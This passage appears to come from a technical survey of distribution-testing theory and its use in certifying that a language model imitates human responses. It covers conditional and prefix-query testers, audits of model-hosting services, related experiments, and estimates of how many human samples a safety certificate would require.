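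With this kind of access, the number of samples needed for identity testing doesn't depend on N. Falahatgar, Jafarpour and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Algorithms for Testing under Conditional Sampling*, start with the kind of coin-toss distribution that Paninski used, where every outcome has probability (1 + 2ε)/N or (1 − 2ε)/N, and consider how to distinguish it from a uniform one. The tester picks two outcomes at random and draws many samples restricted to those two. About half of all pairs contain one outcome of each kind, and the likelier one then comes up with probability ½ + ε instead of ½. Around 1/ε² samples are enough to detect this bias, whether N is ten or 10^130. If one pair shows no bias, the tester tries a few more.

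Real distributions are uneven, so the general test has to choose its comparisons more carefully. It starts by drawing outcomes from the known distribution, here the model's, to find one that the model gives too often. Suppose the model's only fault is a reply that it gives with probability ε and the human never gives. A tester who picked uniformly from the full list of N replies would find it with probability 1/N on each try, but a draw from the model finds it with probability ε.

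The tester then needs to compare this reply with something about as likely, because otherwise the human would nearly always give the more likely of the two. Using the model's probabilities, the tester divides all the replies that are no likelier than the suspicious one into groups, each with a total probability between one and two times that of the suspicious reply. It makes the human choose between the suspicious reply and a random group, and checks whether the reply comes up as often as the model predicts. If the human also gives most of these groups too rarely, the tester can detect the shortfall from ordinary samples. If the human gives some groups too rarely and others too often, the tester compares the groups with one another. Falahatgar and colleagues prove that the procedure takes about 1/ε² queries, up to logarithmic factors, and no tester can do better.

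### Why closeness testing still depends on N

When both distributions are unknown, the tester can still find suspicious replies by drawing samples, but it can't build the groups. It doesn't know which replies are rarer than the suspicious one or how much probability those replies have in total.

Falahatgar and colleagues avoid this problem by putting each possible reply into a set with probability ρ, then removing replies that are much likelier than the suspicious one. For the right ρ, the remaining set as a whole is about as likely as the suspicious reply. The right ρ could be anywhere from 1/N to 1, but a rough value is good enough, so there are only about log N candidates. If the suspicious reply hardly ever comes up when the tester samples from it and the set together, the set is too likely and the tester lowers ρ. Otherwise the tester raises ρ. This binary search takes about log log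 N steps.

This growth is extremely slow. With logarithms to base 2, log log N is 4.3 for a million outcomes and 8.8 for 10^130. But Acharya, Canonne and Kamath (2018), in *A Chasm Between Identity and Equivalence Testing with Conditional Queries*, proved a lower bound of √(log log N), so no closeness test can avoid growth entirely.

The argument treats the names of the outcomes as meaningless. The tester then learns from each answer only whether it repeats an earlier answer and which of the earlier sets contain it. A test with q queries can therefore unfold in at most about 2^(q²) ways, and Acharya and colleagues showed that this number has to grow as a power of log N. So q must be at least about √(log log N), and this method can't give a higher bound. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and Kumar (2023), in *Tight Lower Bound on Equivalence Testing in Conditional Sampling Model*, raised the bound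 to log log N, up to a smaller factor. They analysed a weaker type of query that is easier to study and proved that it is roughly as good as conditional sampling for this problem.

All this assumes that the tester can look at each answer before choosing the next set. *Tight Bounds for Equivalence Testing with Non-Adaptive Conditional Samples* (Kamath, 2026) determines how many samples are needed when the tester must fix every set in advance, as with a questionnaire sent to everyone at once. The table gives the number of samples that is enough in each case, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. *Optimal mass estimation in the conditional sampling model* (Adar, Fischer and Levi, 2025) gives the best result for closeness testing with sets chosen along the way.

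| Access | One distribution known | Both unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples | √N/ε² | max(N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √N/ε²) |
| Sets fixed in advance | log N/ε² | log N/ε² |
| Sets chosen along the way | 1/ε² | log log N/ε + 1/ε⁵ |

With sets fixed in advance, the gap between identity and closeness testing disappears. Kamath's lower bound uses distributions supported on a random collection of outcomes whose size could be 2, 4, 8 and so on up to N. A query is useful only if its set contains a few of these outcomes. With none or one, the answer is the same whether or not the sources differ, and with many, the difference is spread too thinly to detect. Any fixed set is therefore useful for only a few of the log N possible sizes, and the tester has to cover them all. Kamath also points out that the identity test of Falahatgar and colleagues needs only one follow-up round of queries chosen after seeing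 the first answers, which would reduce the number of queries from log N/ε² to 1/ε².

Conditional sampling also makes the number of queries needed for tolerant testing hardly depend on N, whereas with ordinary samples the number needed is nearly proportional to N. Adar and colleagues estimate the TV between two unknown distributions to within ε with about (log log N)/ε² + 1/ε⁷ queries, and they cite an earlier result of 1/ε⁴ when one distribution is known. These numbers grow quickly as ε shrinks. To tell a distance of 0.05 from 0.1, a tester needs an estimate within 0.025, which makes 1/ε⁴ about 2.6 million and 1/ε⁷ about 164 billion. That is no better than ordinary sampling for a million outcomes, but it is far better for text, where ordinary sampling would take more than 10^128 answers.

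### Sequences and prefix queries

It is hard to sample from a source restricted to an arbitrary set of long texts, but a tester can restrict a language model to texts with a given beginning by supplying that beginning and getting the next token. This is called a prefix query.

Theorists have also studied queries that fix any chosen positions in a sequence, such as the first and last words of an email. About L² of these queries are enough to test identity for arbitrary distributions over sequences of L steps, according to *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy* (2025). A model that writes from left to right can't directly produce a beginning that fits a given ending, so prefix queries are more practical.

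Price and colleagues ask how many prefix queries it takes to estimate the TV between two sources of L-step texts to within ε, with 90% probability. Comparing this estimate with a threshold gives a tolerant test. In the table, K is the number of options at each step and σ² is the noise level, which is explained below. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| What a query returns | Queries that are enough | Queries that any method needs |
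|---|---|---|
| One random next token | L²K/ε² | LK/ε² |
| All next-token probabilities, with noise | (L + L²σ²)/ε² | (L + Lσ²)/ε² |
| All next-token probabilities, exactly | L/ε² | L/ε² |

For 100 steps, 20 options and ε = 0.1, this is 20 million queries with random tokens or 10,000 with exact probabilities. An ordinary identity test would need about 10^67 samples. The best previous method for random tokens took L³V/ε⁵ queries, where V is the size of the whole vocabulary. For the Qwen models, V is 151,643, thousands of times larger than K.

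### Estimating the distance from probabilities

The method for exact probabilities is short enough to give in full. It rests on a third way of writing TV, as an average over outputs X from one of the sources:

TV(P, Q) = average of max(0, 1 − Q(X)/P(X)), with X drawn from P.

Only outputs that P gives more often than Q contribute, and multiplying each contribution by P(X) gives the excess P(X) − Q(X). With the model as P and the clerk as Q, passing the email to a manager scores 1 − 0.25/0.27, or 0.074, and paying at once scores 1 − 0.01/0.04, or 0.75. The other two replies score zero. The average over the model's replies is 0.27 × 0.074 + 0.04 × 0.75, or 0.05, which is the total variation distance between the model and the clerk.

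To apply this to long texts, the tester takes these steps:

1. Generate a complete text from P, one token at a time.
2. At each position, look up the probability that P gives to the token that actually came next, and do the same for Q.
3. Add up the logarithms for each source. The difference between the two totals is the logarithm of Q(X)/P(X).
4. Compute the score, and repeat with new texts until the average is accurate enough.

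Every score is between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, and ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) texts are enough. For ε = 0.1 and a 1% chance of error, that is 265 texts. This number doesn't depend on the length L of the texts or on how many texts are possible. Length affects only the number of queries, which is about 3L to generate and score each text.

The tester has to compare whole texts because TV, unlike the KL divergence, is not a sum of contributions from the separate steps. Price and colleagues suggest that practitioners still measure KL largely because it can be added up this way, even though it tends to be infinite.

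In the worst case, even a cleverer method can't avoid reading every text to the end. Price and colleagues construct two sources whose texts fall into many blocks according to their first few tokens. Within each block, only one route continues, and the sources can differ only at its last token. Each query reveals roughly one more token of the route, so learning whether the sources agree in a single block takes about L queries. The TV is the fraction of blocks in which they disagree, and estimating a fraction to within ε takes about 1/ε² blocks.

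### When the tester sees only the next token

A tester without access to probabilities has to estimate them by requesting the next token many times after the same beginning and counting the results. It then estimates a text's probability as the product of L estimated frequencies, whose errors accumulate. With r samples at each position, the average squared relative error of the product is about LK/r, so r must be several times LK for the estimate to be useful. Since a text has L positions, estimating its probability takes about L²K queries.

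Price and colleagues also use a different scoring rule. They draw texts from both sources equally often and average |P(X) − Q(X)|/(P(X) + Q(X)), which again equals the TV. A small relative error in either probability changes this score only slightly.

Estimating every text's probability accurately enough for a final error of ε would bring the total to L²K/ε⁴. Price and colleagues reduce this by a factor of 1/ε² with multilevel Monte Carlo, a standard technique in statistics. The tester first scores many texts roughly. It then takes fewer texts, scores each one both roughly and with twice as many answers, and uses the average difference as a correction. Further rounds keep doubling the number of answers to correct the remaining error. Each doubling means about twice as many answers per text, but it also halves the variance of the correction, so half as many texts are enough and every round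 needs about the same number of answers.

The noisy case covers sources that return slightly different probabilities each time. σ² is the average variance of the returned probabilities relative to their true values. A single random token counts as a very noisy report that gives probability 1 to that token and 0 to the rest. Its σ² is just below K. When σ² is below 1/L, noise has little effect on the number of queries needed. In measurements on five Qwen models, σ² was far below K, so even noisy probabilities are much more useful than tokens alone.

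For the lower bound with random tokens, Price and colleagues use a source that nearly always outputs a "stay" token. At each step it has a 1/L chance of escaping, and it outputs a draw from a hidden distribution over about K outcomes only when it escapes. A long text has about a 63% chance of containing an escape, so the TV between two such sources is about 63% of the TV between their hidden distributions. But each query has only a 1/L chance of yielding a draw from the hidden distribution. Estimating the distance between the hidden distributions takes about K/ε² draws, up to a logarithmic factor, and therefore about LK/ε² queries.

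The number of queries known to be enough is therefore L times the number known to be necessary, which is a hundredfold gap for a text of 100 steps. The higher number may be hard to lower, because estimating the probability of an individual sequence takes at least about L²/ε² queries, even with two options per step. But a tester who wants only the TV might be able to avoid estimating individual probabilities, so whether fewer queries would be enough is still an open question.

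### What a tester can ask of a person

A tester who knows the model's probabilities exactly still has to use about LK answers at each position to estimate the human's probability for each text.

People can't report the probabilities behind their choices, which rules out the most efficient method. Another theorem allows noisy probabilities, but it requires the reports to be correct on average, and a person's rough guesses may not be. A model's reports meet this requirement by definition, as Price and colleagues explain, because the model draws its tokens from the same noisy probabilities that it reports. But a clerk who claims to refuse about one email in ten doesn't use that number to decide, so the guess can be badly off, and averaging many such guesses won't correct it.

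Prefix queries seem more natural, because an experimenter can show someone a half-finished exchange and ask for the next message. But with 100 steps and 20 options, LK is 2,000, so the method needs thousands of independent answers at every point along a single text. A developer can rerun a model from exactly the same state, but a person who sees the same exchange again remembers the first time, so their answers aren't independent. Price and colleagues give independence between repeated queries as the main caveat for their noisy case.

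Asking a new person each time restores the independence, but it changes what the tester is measuring. Suppose half of all clerks write two formal messages in a row and the other half write two casual ones. In a relay, where a different clerk writes each message, half of the exchanges will mix the two styles, which no single clerk does, so the TV distance between relay exchanges and real ones is ½. A model that copied individual clerks perfectly would fail a test against the relay. The experimenter could show a formal opening only to clerks who would have written it, but finding those clerks would again require waiting for random samples.

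Another difficulty is that restricting the replies a person can give may change how they choose among them. Acharya and colleagues give stratified polling as an example of conditional sampling in social science, but a pollster who interviews only nurses restricts who answers, not what they answer. To restrict the answers, a tester would have to tell the clerk to either refuse or pay. The theorems assume that the clerk would then refuse 14 times for every payment, as in ordinary work, but a clerk who can no longer ask for the invoice might refuse every time. The tester can avoid this problem by collecting ordinary replies and discarding those outside the set. For two replies out of a million equally likely ones, that means collecting about 500,000 replies for each one kept, which removes the advantage of conditional sampling.

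### Starting from a prediction

A tester may already have a reasonable prediction of the human distribution, perhaps from last year's answers. *Optimal Algorithms for Augmented Testing of Discrete Distributions* (Aliakbarpour, Indyk and colleagues, 2024) gives a tester that uses such a prediction without trusting it. The tester needs only ordinary samples, which people can provide. Given a guess α at the TV between the prediction and the true distribution, it accepts, rejects, or reports that the TV is larger than α. In the last case, it raises α and runs again with more samples. An accept or reject is as reliable as in an ordinary test, however bad the prediction is.

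For closeness testing, the cost falls to

N^(2/3) α^(1/3)/ε^(4/3) + √N/ε².

With a million outcomes and ε = 0.1, a prediction within 0.1 of the truth reduces the first term from 215,000 to 100,000, which equals the second term, so better predictions save little more. For text, the first term dominates, and a prediction within 0.1 cuts the number of samples roughly in half, but the number is still impossibly large. In experiments on distributions designed to be hard, the new tester matched the ordinary one's accuracy with less than a twentieth of the samples. On network traffic data, it needed up to 40% fewer samples.

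A prediction of human behaviour reduces the number of samples needed for identity testing only when it disagrees with the model. Let d be the TV distance between the prediction and the model. If d is at most α, the tester still needs about √N/ε² samples. If d is larger, about 1/(d − α)² samples can be enough, because the tester can pick the event on which the prediction and the model differ most and check how often the human produces it. With d = 0.3 and α = 0.1, that is 25 answers, ignoring constants. But a test with so few samples can only reject the model or discredit the prediction. Old human data can therefore reduce the number of new answers needed to reject a bad imitator, but not the number needed to certify a good one.

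Aliakbarpour and colleagues also warn that the value of α at which the tester stops may be far below the prediction's true distance. A developer therefore can't use it to estimate how close anything is to the human distribution.

### Intervals, for answers that are numbers

Some answers have a natural order, such as the number of days a clerk gives a customer to pay. Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning*, study testers that can restrict an unknown source to any interval and compare it with a known distribution. Earlier methods took about log² N queries in the worst case. The number of queries the new tester needs depends on how smooth the distributions are and not on N, so it can handle answers with no upper limit. The tester is also tolerant, and the number of queries grows as 1/(ε₂ − ε₁)⁴.

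To estimate the probability of a target number, the tester draws from the source within a wide interval around the target, then shrinks the interval so that it extends only as far as the number drawn. It repeats this until only the target is left. After smoothing to make the distribution continuous, the average number of steps equals minus the natural logarithm of the target's probability, so a one-in-a-million target takes about 14 steps. In experiments on programs that generate random numbers, the tester was up to 1,000 times faster than the best worst-case method.

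Experimenters can easily restrict those programs to an interval because they control the random input. Restricting a person to an interval requires another forced choice. Dictionary order groups texts with the same beginning, but probabilities are far from smooth along it. A common word can be next to strings of letters that nobody would ever write, and these jumps in probability make the method require many queries.

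### Comparing a source with an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues still use ordinary samples, but their known distribution is a weighted automaton. Because its strings can have any length, their tester first finds a length beyond which the automaton puts less than ε/3 of its probability. It rejects the source if more than ε/3 of the samples are longer than that, and otherwise runs a tolerant identity test on the shorter strings. If there are k strings up to the chosen length, the tester needs about √k/ε² + k/log k samples, the same form as in *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages*.

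According to the theorem, the procedure passes whenever the ℓ1 distance is below ε and rejects whenever it is above ε, but no test can guarantee this from a finite sample. The tolerant test inside the procedure uses thresholds of ε/3 and ε. A pass therefore supports only the weaker claim that the ℓ1 distance is below about 5ε/3, because the short strings can contribute up to ε and each source's long strings up to ε/3.

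For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and strings of up to ten tokens, k is about 10^47 and the test needs about 10^45 samples. The test is much better suited to short sequences of simple decisions. If a clerk handles each request in at most ten yes-or-no steps, there are 2,047 possible sequences, and at ε = 0.1 the formula gives about 4,800 samples, ignoring constant factors.

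## Experiments on language models and on human answers

Researchers have run tests like these on language models. Most wanted to check whether a company that sells access to a particular model is running that model. A few have compared models with people, using different statistics and the opposite starting assumption.

### Is a service running the model it advertises?

Many companies sell access to the same freely downloadable models. A company can save money by storing a model's weights less precisely (quantization), and its customers have no direct way to notice. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting such changes as closeness testing between the service's outputs and those of a trusted copy of the model.

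In the main experiments, each source continued 25 short extracts from Wikipedia about ten times each, writing up to 50 tokens. About 10^255 continuations of that length are possible, so a closeness test with a worst-case guarantee would need more than 10^170 samples. Gao and colleagues used 250 from each source. Their test estimates an MMD, with a kernel that counts positions at which two continuations of the same extract have the same token. It rejects equality if continuations from different sources match at clearly fewer positions than continuations from the same source.

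To measure the test's power, the experimenters altered five models. They quantized each model to three different degrees or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power was 77.4%. It was much less likely to detect the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. A statistic of the same form as the one Chan and colleagues proved optimal in the worst case did worse than the kernel, because it relies on exact repeats and two 50-token replies are rarely identical.

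In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that sold versions of Meta's Llama models, and flagged 11 as different from Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some differences were large. By the kernel's measure, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

The companies behind the other 20 services can conclude very little from passing. The audit accepted a match with either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version, and it failed a service only if the test rejected equality in at least half of ten rounds. If one round detects a difference 30% of the time, and the rounds are independent, the service passes the audit 85% of the time. Together.ai had disclosed that it used quantization, though perhaps not for every model in the audit, and all its services passed. (Liang co-founded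 the company, as the paper declares.)

Even an unlimited number of replies would not show that the model matches the clerk, because the kernel compares each position separately. Suppose an email contains two invoices. The clerk pays both half the time and refuses both otherwise. The model always pays one and refuses the other, choosing at random which to pay. At each position, "pay" and "refuse" are equally common in both sources, so the MMD is exactly zero. But the clerk and the model never give the same reply, so the TV is 1.

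Price and colleagues report that Cai and others later found the test less effective against subtle substitutions, such as using lower-precision arithmetic or a different model only part of the time. The weakness against part-time substitution follows from the definition of the MMD. If a company sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, the TV is a tenth of what a complete swap would produce, while the squared MMD, which the test estimates, is a hundredth.

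### Ranks and shared random numbers

Zhu and others proposed a rank-based test in 2025 to detect smaller changes. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *DiFR*. For each prompt, the customer draws one reply from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then scores each reply by how highly the trusted model ranks its tokens. If the service has the same distribution as the trusted copy, its reply is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the order of scores, so over many prompts its places should be spread evenly. Price and colleagues say the test improves detection but note that its analysis depends on assumptions about how the ranks behave.

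The design would suit a comparison with people, because it requires only one human answer per prompt. But the score reduces each answer to a single number, so payments to the right and wrong accounts could get the same score. Evenly spread ranks would also mean only that the test had found no difference.

Karvonen and colleagues instead use the fact that a language model picks its tokens with random numbers generated from a starting value, called the seed. If the service and the trusted copy use the same seed, more than 98% of their tokens are identical, and the size of the remaining disagreements shows whether something is wrong. This method almost perfectly identifies models quantized to four bits after 300 tokens of output, whereas the main experiments of Gao and colleagues used up to 12,500 tokens from each source. The method can't be used to compare a model with people, because a person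 has no seed to share.

Karvonen and colleagues also allow for harmless differences. They first measure how much properly run copies of the model disagree, for example on different graphics chips, and flag a service only if it falls outside that range. But with the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, allowing for the differences between two types of chip made it hard to detect a small increase in the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are.

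### The same weights on two engines

An inference engine is a program that carries out a model's calculations. Price and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with identical weights on two such engines, vLLM and SGLang. Each engine wrote 512 stories of 500 tokens about a robot learning to paint, choosing from the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Scoring every story under both engines gave an estimated TV of 0.586.

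Sampling error can't explain such a large distance. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average over 1,024 stories is within about 0.04 of its true value with 95% confidence. Noise in the probabilities can't explain it either. When the experimenters scored the same story repeatedly under the original conditions, a token's probability typically varied by about 0.03%. If these variations are independent, they add up to less than 1% over 500 tokens.

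In a separate experiment, Price and colleagues measured the noise floor by estimating the TV distance between one setup and an independent copy of itself. The true distance is zero, but noise makes the estimate positive. Averaging more repeated scores lowers the estimate. The team then compared different routines for one part of the model's calculations. For one pair, the estimated distance fell along with the noise floor, which showed that the two routines were the same. For another pair, it levelled off at a positive value, so those routines produce different distributions.

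Half of the TV between the engines comes from small differences in token probabilities that accumulate over a story. At a typical token, the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by about 0.05. If the differences are independent, they add up to about 1.1 over 500 tokens, so one engine gives the whole story about three times the probability that the other does. The other half of the TV comes from stories with at least one token that is among the top 20 on one engine but not on the other.

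The result also depends heavily on the conditions:

| Change to the original measurement | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.586 |
| Prompt asks for computer code | 0.37 |
| Engines choose from the 5 most likely tokens | 0.86 |
| Engines choose from the 100 most likely tokens | 0.45 |
| Same stories, scored in batches of 256 | 0.363 |
| Same stories, scored in batches of 1,024 | 0.423 |

Batches matter because an engine processes many texts at once, and the size of the batch affects how it rounds its calculations. The last two rows are not strictly TVs, since the experimenters changed the batches only for scoring, not for writing. The way a tester obtains the probabilities matters too. SGLang's built-in function for scoring a finished text gave a probability of zero to 37% of the stories that SGLang had just written. Price and colleagues avoided this by making each engine go through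 the story again token by token, as if writing it.

A certificate therefore has to name the engine and its settings as well as the model. If a person's distribution were within 0.05 of this model on vLLM, it would be at least 0.53 away from the same model on SGLang. Yet it's hard to believe that only one of the two would be safe. A TV of 0.586 is large enough to include a dangerous difference, but it doesn't show that there is one. Over hundreds of tokens, it can come largely from rounding errors that don't matter. For the same reason, an imitator with only harmless faults could fail a strict test on long texts.

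The experiment also shows how much a tester gains from reading a model's exact probabilities, whereas a tester who studies people can only draw samples. Half of the stories contained a token with a probability of about 0.0008 or less. Estimating such a probability by drawing tokens and counting them would take more than a thousand draws at that position. Price and colleagues tried a simple version of this with 250,000 draws per story, and the estimate still fell far short of 0.586. On an artificial example where they knew the true distance, estimating it from draws took about 600 times as many queries as estimating it from exact probabilities.

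### Recognising a model's code

In *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025) assume almost the same access that someone testing a model that imitates a human would have. An investigator has a collection of programs of unknown origin and a language model that can write programs and compute their probabilities. The investigator wants to know whether the model wrote most of the collection or very little of it.

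Their tool, Anubis, adapts the tolerant identity test from *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*:

1. Draw as many new programs from the model as there are in the collection.
2. Compute the model's probability for every program in both sets, and sort the programs into buckets so that probabilities within a bucket differ by at most a factor of two.
3. Compare how the two sets are spread over the buckets, and reject if the difference is too large.
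4. Within each bucket, compare how often each program appears in the two sets, using a statistic like that of Chan and colleagues. Reject if it is too large, and otherwise accept.

The comparison between buckets detects when a collection's programs are generally more probable, or less probable, under the model than the programs the model generates. The comparison within buckets is meant to detect differences among programs to which the model assigns about the same probability.

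The experimenters took 164 programming problems and had three small models write 2,000 solutions to each. They mixed solutions from different models in varying proportions and ran Anubis on each problem separately. Anubis had an AUROC above 0.9 in distinguishing collections with at least 90% of their programs from the target model from those with at most 20%. The AUROC is the probability that a test ranks a random pair, one of each kind, in the right order, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Anubis clearly outperformed detectGPT, an earlier tool that evaluates texts one at a time. With 1,000 programs per problem, Anubis was still at least 80% reliable.

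These numbers are far smaller than the theory requires, which is encouraging, but the task was also much easier than certifying an imitator. A collection with 90% of its programs from the target is within a TV of 0.1 of the target, while one with 20% could be as far away as 0.8. A safety test might have to separate 0.05 from 0.1. An AUROC of 0.9 doesn't limit the rate of false certification, because it averages over all thresholds and a certificate has to use a single one. If human programmers had supplied the collections, the experiment would have needed 2,000 solutions to each problem, or 328,000 in total.

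### Replacing one person in a group

Studies that compare models with people more often use equivalence tests, which a model passes only if the data show that it is close enough to people. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether GPT-4o mini could replace one annotator in a group of people labeling data without changing how well the group agreed.

The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The study replaced each person in turn with the model and compared the average alpha with that of the all-human group. The margin, or largest allowed change in alpha, was a fraction (such as 0.5 or 0.8) of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people.

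The experimenters used 100 items from each of two datasets. In MovieLens, people rate films from 1 to 5, and each group had 19 people. In PolitiFact, people judge the truth of political statements on a three-level scale, and each group had 43. As a control, the experimenters replaced people with random labels. A p-value below 0.05 counted as a pass.

| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
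| Alpha, one person replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p-value for the model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| p-value for random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The model passed on MovieLens and failed on PolitiFact. The failure is more likely due to the margin than to the difficulty of checking facts, which is the explanation He and colleagues give. Their explanation doesn't fit the results well, because on PolitiFact the model changed alpha by only 0.002, far less than the average margin, and random labels came closer to passing than the model did. The margin varied between runs by almost as much as its average size. In a run where the two human groups happened to agree equally well, it would be close to zero and nothing could pass.

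Replacing a single annotator also has little effect on alpha, and He and colleagues show that this effect shrinks in proportion to the size of the group. In a group of 43, even someone labelling at random lowers alpha only from 0.098 to 0.090. Adding people to the group therefore makes a bad model harder to detect. In the PolitiFact results, for example, GPT-4o mini avoided "true" and "false" and kept to the middle of the scale, unlike the people, yet the average alpha hardly changed.

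Another problem is that the p-values depend on the number of bootstrap draws. He and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate how much alpha varies, with each draw taking 40 of the 100 items with replacement. They then used the number of draws as the sample size in the t-test, so more draws shrink the standard error without adding any human data. On MovieLens the p-values did tend to fall as the number of draws rose, which He and colleagues interpret as greater stability. A developer could turn a small difference into a pass by taking more draws.

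### Survey effects and exam questions

In *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, Yang (2026) considers replacing the participants in an experiment with a model to estimate an effect, such as how much more people say they would pay for a product after seeing one advertisement instead of another. Yang proves theorems about when a model can estimate average responses well and proposes a procedure for checking whether a model does.

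The procedure starts with at least 500 pairs of human and model responses, including at least 50 for each condition. The researcher gives up on the model if its bias is as large as the effect, or if its responses vary more than ten times as much as people's. Otherwise, the researcher collects new data and runs the two one-sided tests on the difference between the human effect and the model's. Yang suggests a margin of 0.01 for responses between 0 and 1, or 0.05 standard deviations for standardized effects.

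Testing at such margins requires far more people than most experiments have. An effect is the difference between two averages, so with N people in each condition its standard error is √(2/N) standard deviations. Even if the model's own estimate has no noise, the model can't pass at a margin of 0.05 unless N is above about 2,200. For an 80% chance of passing when the effects are equal, N must be about 6,850. Yang notes that typical studies recruit dozens to hundreds of people, and with 200 per condition even a perfect model would always fail at this margin.

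A pass would also leave most of the distribution unchecked. Yang states that the claim concerns predictions of the average, not equality of response distributions. A model that gave the average human response every time could pass, because the procedure sets a maximum for the model's variability but no minimum. Yang lists safety-critical applications among those the method does not cover.

*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026) compared 1,071 official multiple-choice questions from the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, with two matching sets, one written by GPT-5-nano and one by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same two models then rated the questions from 1 to 5 on 24 criteria, such as clarity, difficulty and the plausibility of the wrong answers. Removing incomplete questions left about 1,000 in each set. A criterion counted as equivalent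 if the two one-sided tests showed that the average ratings of all three sets were within 0.2 standard deviations of one another.

The generated questions passed between 9 and 12 of the 24 criteria, depending on which model was the judge and on whether An compared matched questions or whole sets. They met neither of the standards An had set, which were 24 for strict similarity and 19 for practical similarity. Lack of data doesn't explain the failures, because with a thousand questions per set, the standard error of a difference is about 0.045 standard deviations, small enough that truly equal sets would pass nearly every time.

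The overall averages alone would suggest a close match. GPT-5-nano gave the official questions 4.64 out of 5 and the two generated sets 4.68 and 4.66. The generated questions often failed a criterion by scoring higher than the official ones, which counts as a failure because the goal is to match people. Some failures occurred because the official questions referred to graphs that were lost when An's software converted the questions to text, and Gemini marked those questions down for unsupported claims.

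No human rated any of the questions. Gemini's average ratings were 0.16 to 0.21 points higher than GPT-5-nano's for the same set, a larger gap than either judge found between the official and generated questions. The judges rated each question on its own, so the ratings don't measure how varied a set is. A model that kept writing slight variations on a few good questions could score well on every criterion.

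### Why none of these studies amounts to a certificate

None of these studies certifies that a model is close to the human distribution as a whole. The comparisons between models use complete outputs, but most of the tests for auditing services assume that the two distributions are equal unless the data show otherwise. The comparisons with people require evidence of similarity, but only in an average or an agreement score.

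The method of Price and colleagues comes closest to doing both. It estimates the total variation distance between complete texts, and adding a margin for sampling error gives an upper confidence limit. But it needs the probability of each text under both sources, which a tester can't get for people.

A kernel test needs only samples, so a developer could collect human answers, use the kernel of Gao and colleagues, and make a large distance the null hypothesis, as Liu and Gandy do. If the kernel is scaled so that identical replies score 1, the general bound on sampling error for 250 human answers is 0.22, and a developer relying on that bound could not certify any smaller distance. More answers would reduce the error, but the test would still pass a model that pays one of the two invoices when the clerk always pays both or neither.

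## The number of human samples a certificate would need

The ε a certificate needs depends on what the model will do and how often. If a person would cause some harm in a conversation with probability h, a model certified at ε may cause it with probability up to h + ε. At ε = 0.01, one conversation in a hundred may contain a harm that no human would cause. A company that runs 1,000 conversations a day could have 3,650 such conversations a year, and its certificate would still be correct.

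A developer can choose ε based on how much harm someone is willing to tolerate. If the limit is one extra harm in a million conversations, ε can be at most 0.000001. If the developer instead wants to promise that the model is at most twice as dangerous as a person, ε can't exceed h, the human rate of harm. For the worst harms, h is tiny. For example, if human clerks send money to a fraudster in one reply out of 100,000, ε can be at most 0.00001.

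A model at distance ε may differ from people only in word choice, but the developer has to plan for the worst difference that ε allows.

### The least that any test needs

Suppose a model copies people perfectly, except that in a fraction ε of conversations it does something no human would do. The chance that none of m conversations shows this behaviour is (1 − ε)^m. To bring that chance below 5%, m must be at least ln(20)/ε, or about 3/ε. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives the same formula for any confidence level, which gives about 4.6/ε for 99% confidence.

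Conversations with a model are easy to collect, but someone has to recognise an inhuman act when it appears. A closeness test doesn't come with a list of such acts, so the tester has to learn from human answers what people do. Suppose the model does something unusual with probability ε, and people either do it equally often or never. The tester can't rule out either possibility until the act appears in a human answer. Even if people do it as often as the model, the probability that none of m human answers contains it is (1 − ε)^m.

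The chance of passing the bad model and the chance of failing the perfect one must therefore add up to at least (1 − ε)^m. Keeping both at 5% takes at least 2.3/ε human answers. If a perfect model must almost never fail, the number rises to about 3/ε.

A person might write a 1,000-token answer, roughly 750 words, in an hour. The floor of 3/ε answers would then take 30 hours to write at ε = 0.1, 300 hours at ε = 0.01, and 3 million hours, or 1,500 years of full-time work, at ε = 0.000001. This floor applies even if the tester knows exactly which act to look for.

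### A budget for 1,000 tokens

A tester who doesn't know where to look needs far more samples. With 20 options at each of 1,000 steps, the number of possible texts, N, is about 10^1301. An identity test needs about √N, or 10^650, complete human texts even before the division by ε². A tolerant test that separates a distance of 0.05 from 0.1 needs about 10^1299. Changing ε or the confidence level hardly affects numbers of this size.

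Prefix queries, which ask people only for the next token, greatly reduce the number of human samples needed. The method of Price and colleagues needs about L²K/ε² queries, including about LK = 20,000 at every position of each text it scores. Their lower bound for the worst case is LK/(ε² log K).

The table converts both into working years of 2,000 hours, at ten seconds per answer.

| ε | Queries that are enough | Working years | Queries that any method needs | Working years |
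|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 × 10^9 | 2,800 | 7 × 10^5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10^11 | 280,000 | 7 × 10^7 | 90 |
| 0.000001 | 2 × 10^19 | 28 trillion | 7 × 10^15 | 9 billion |

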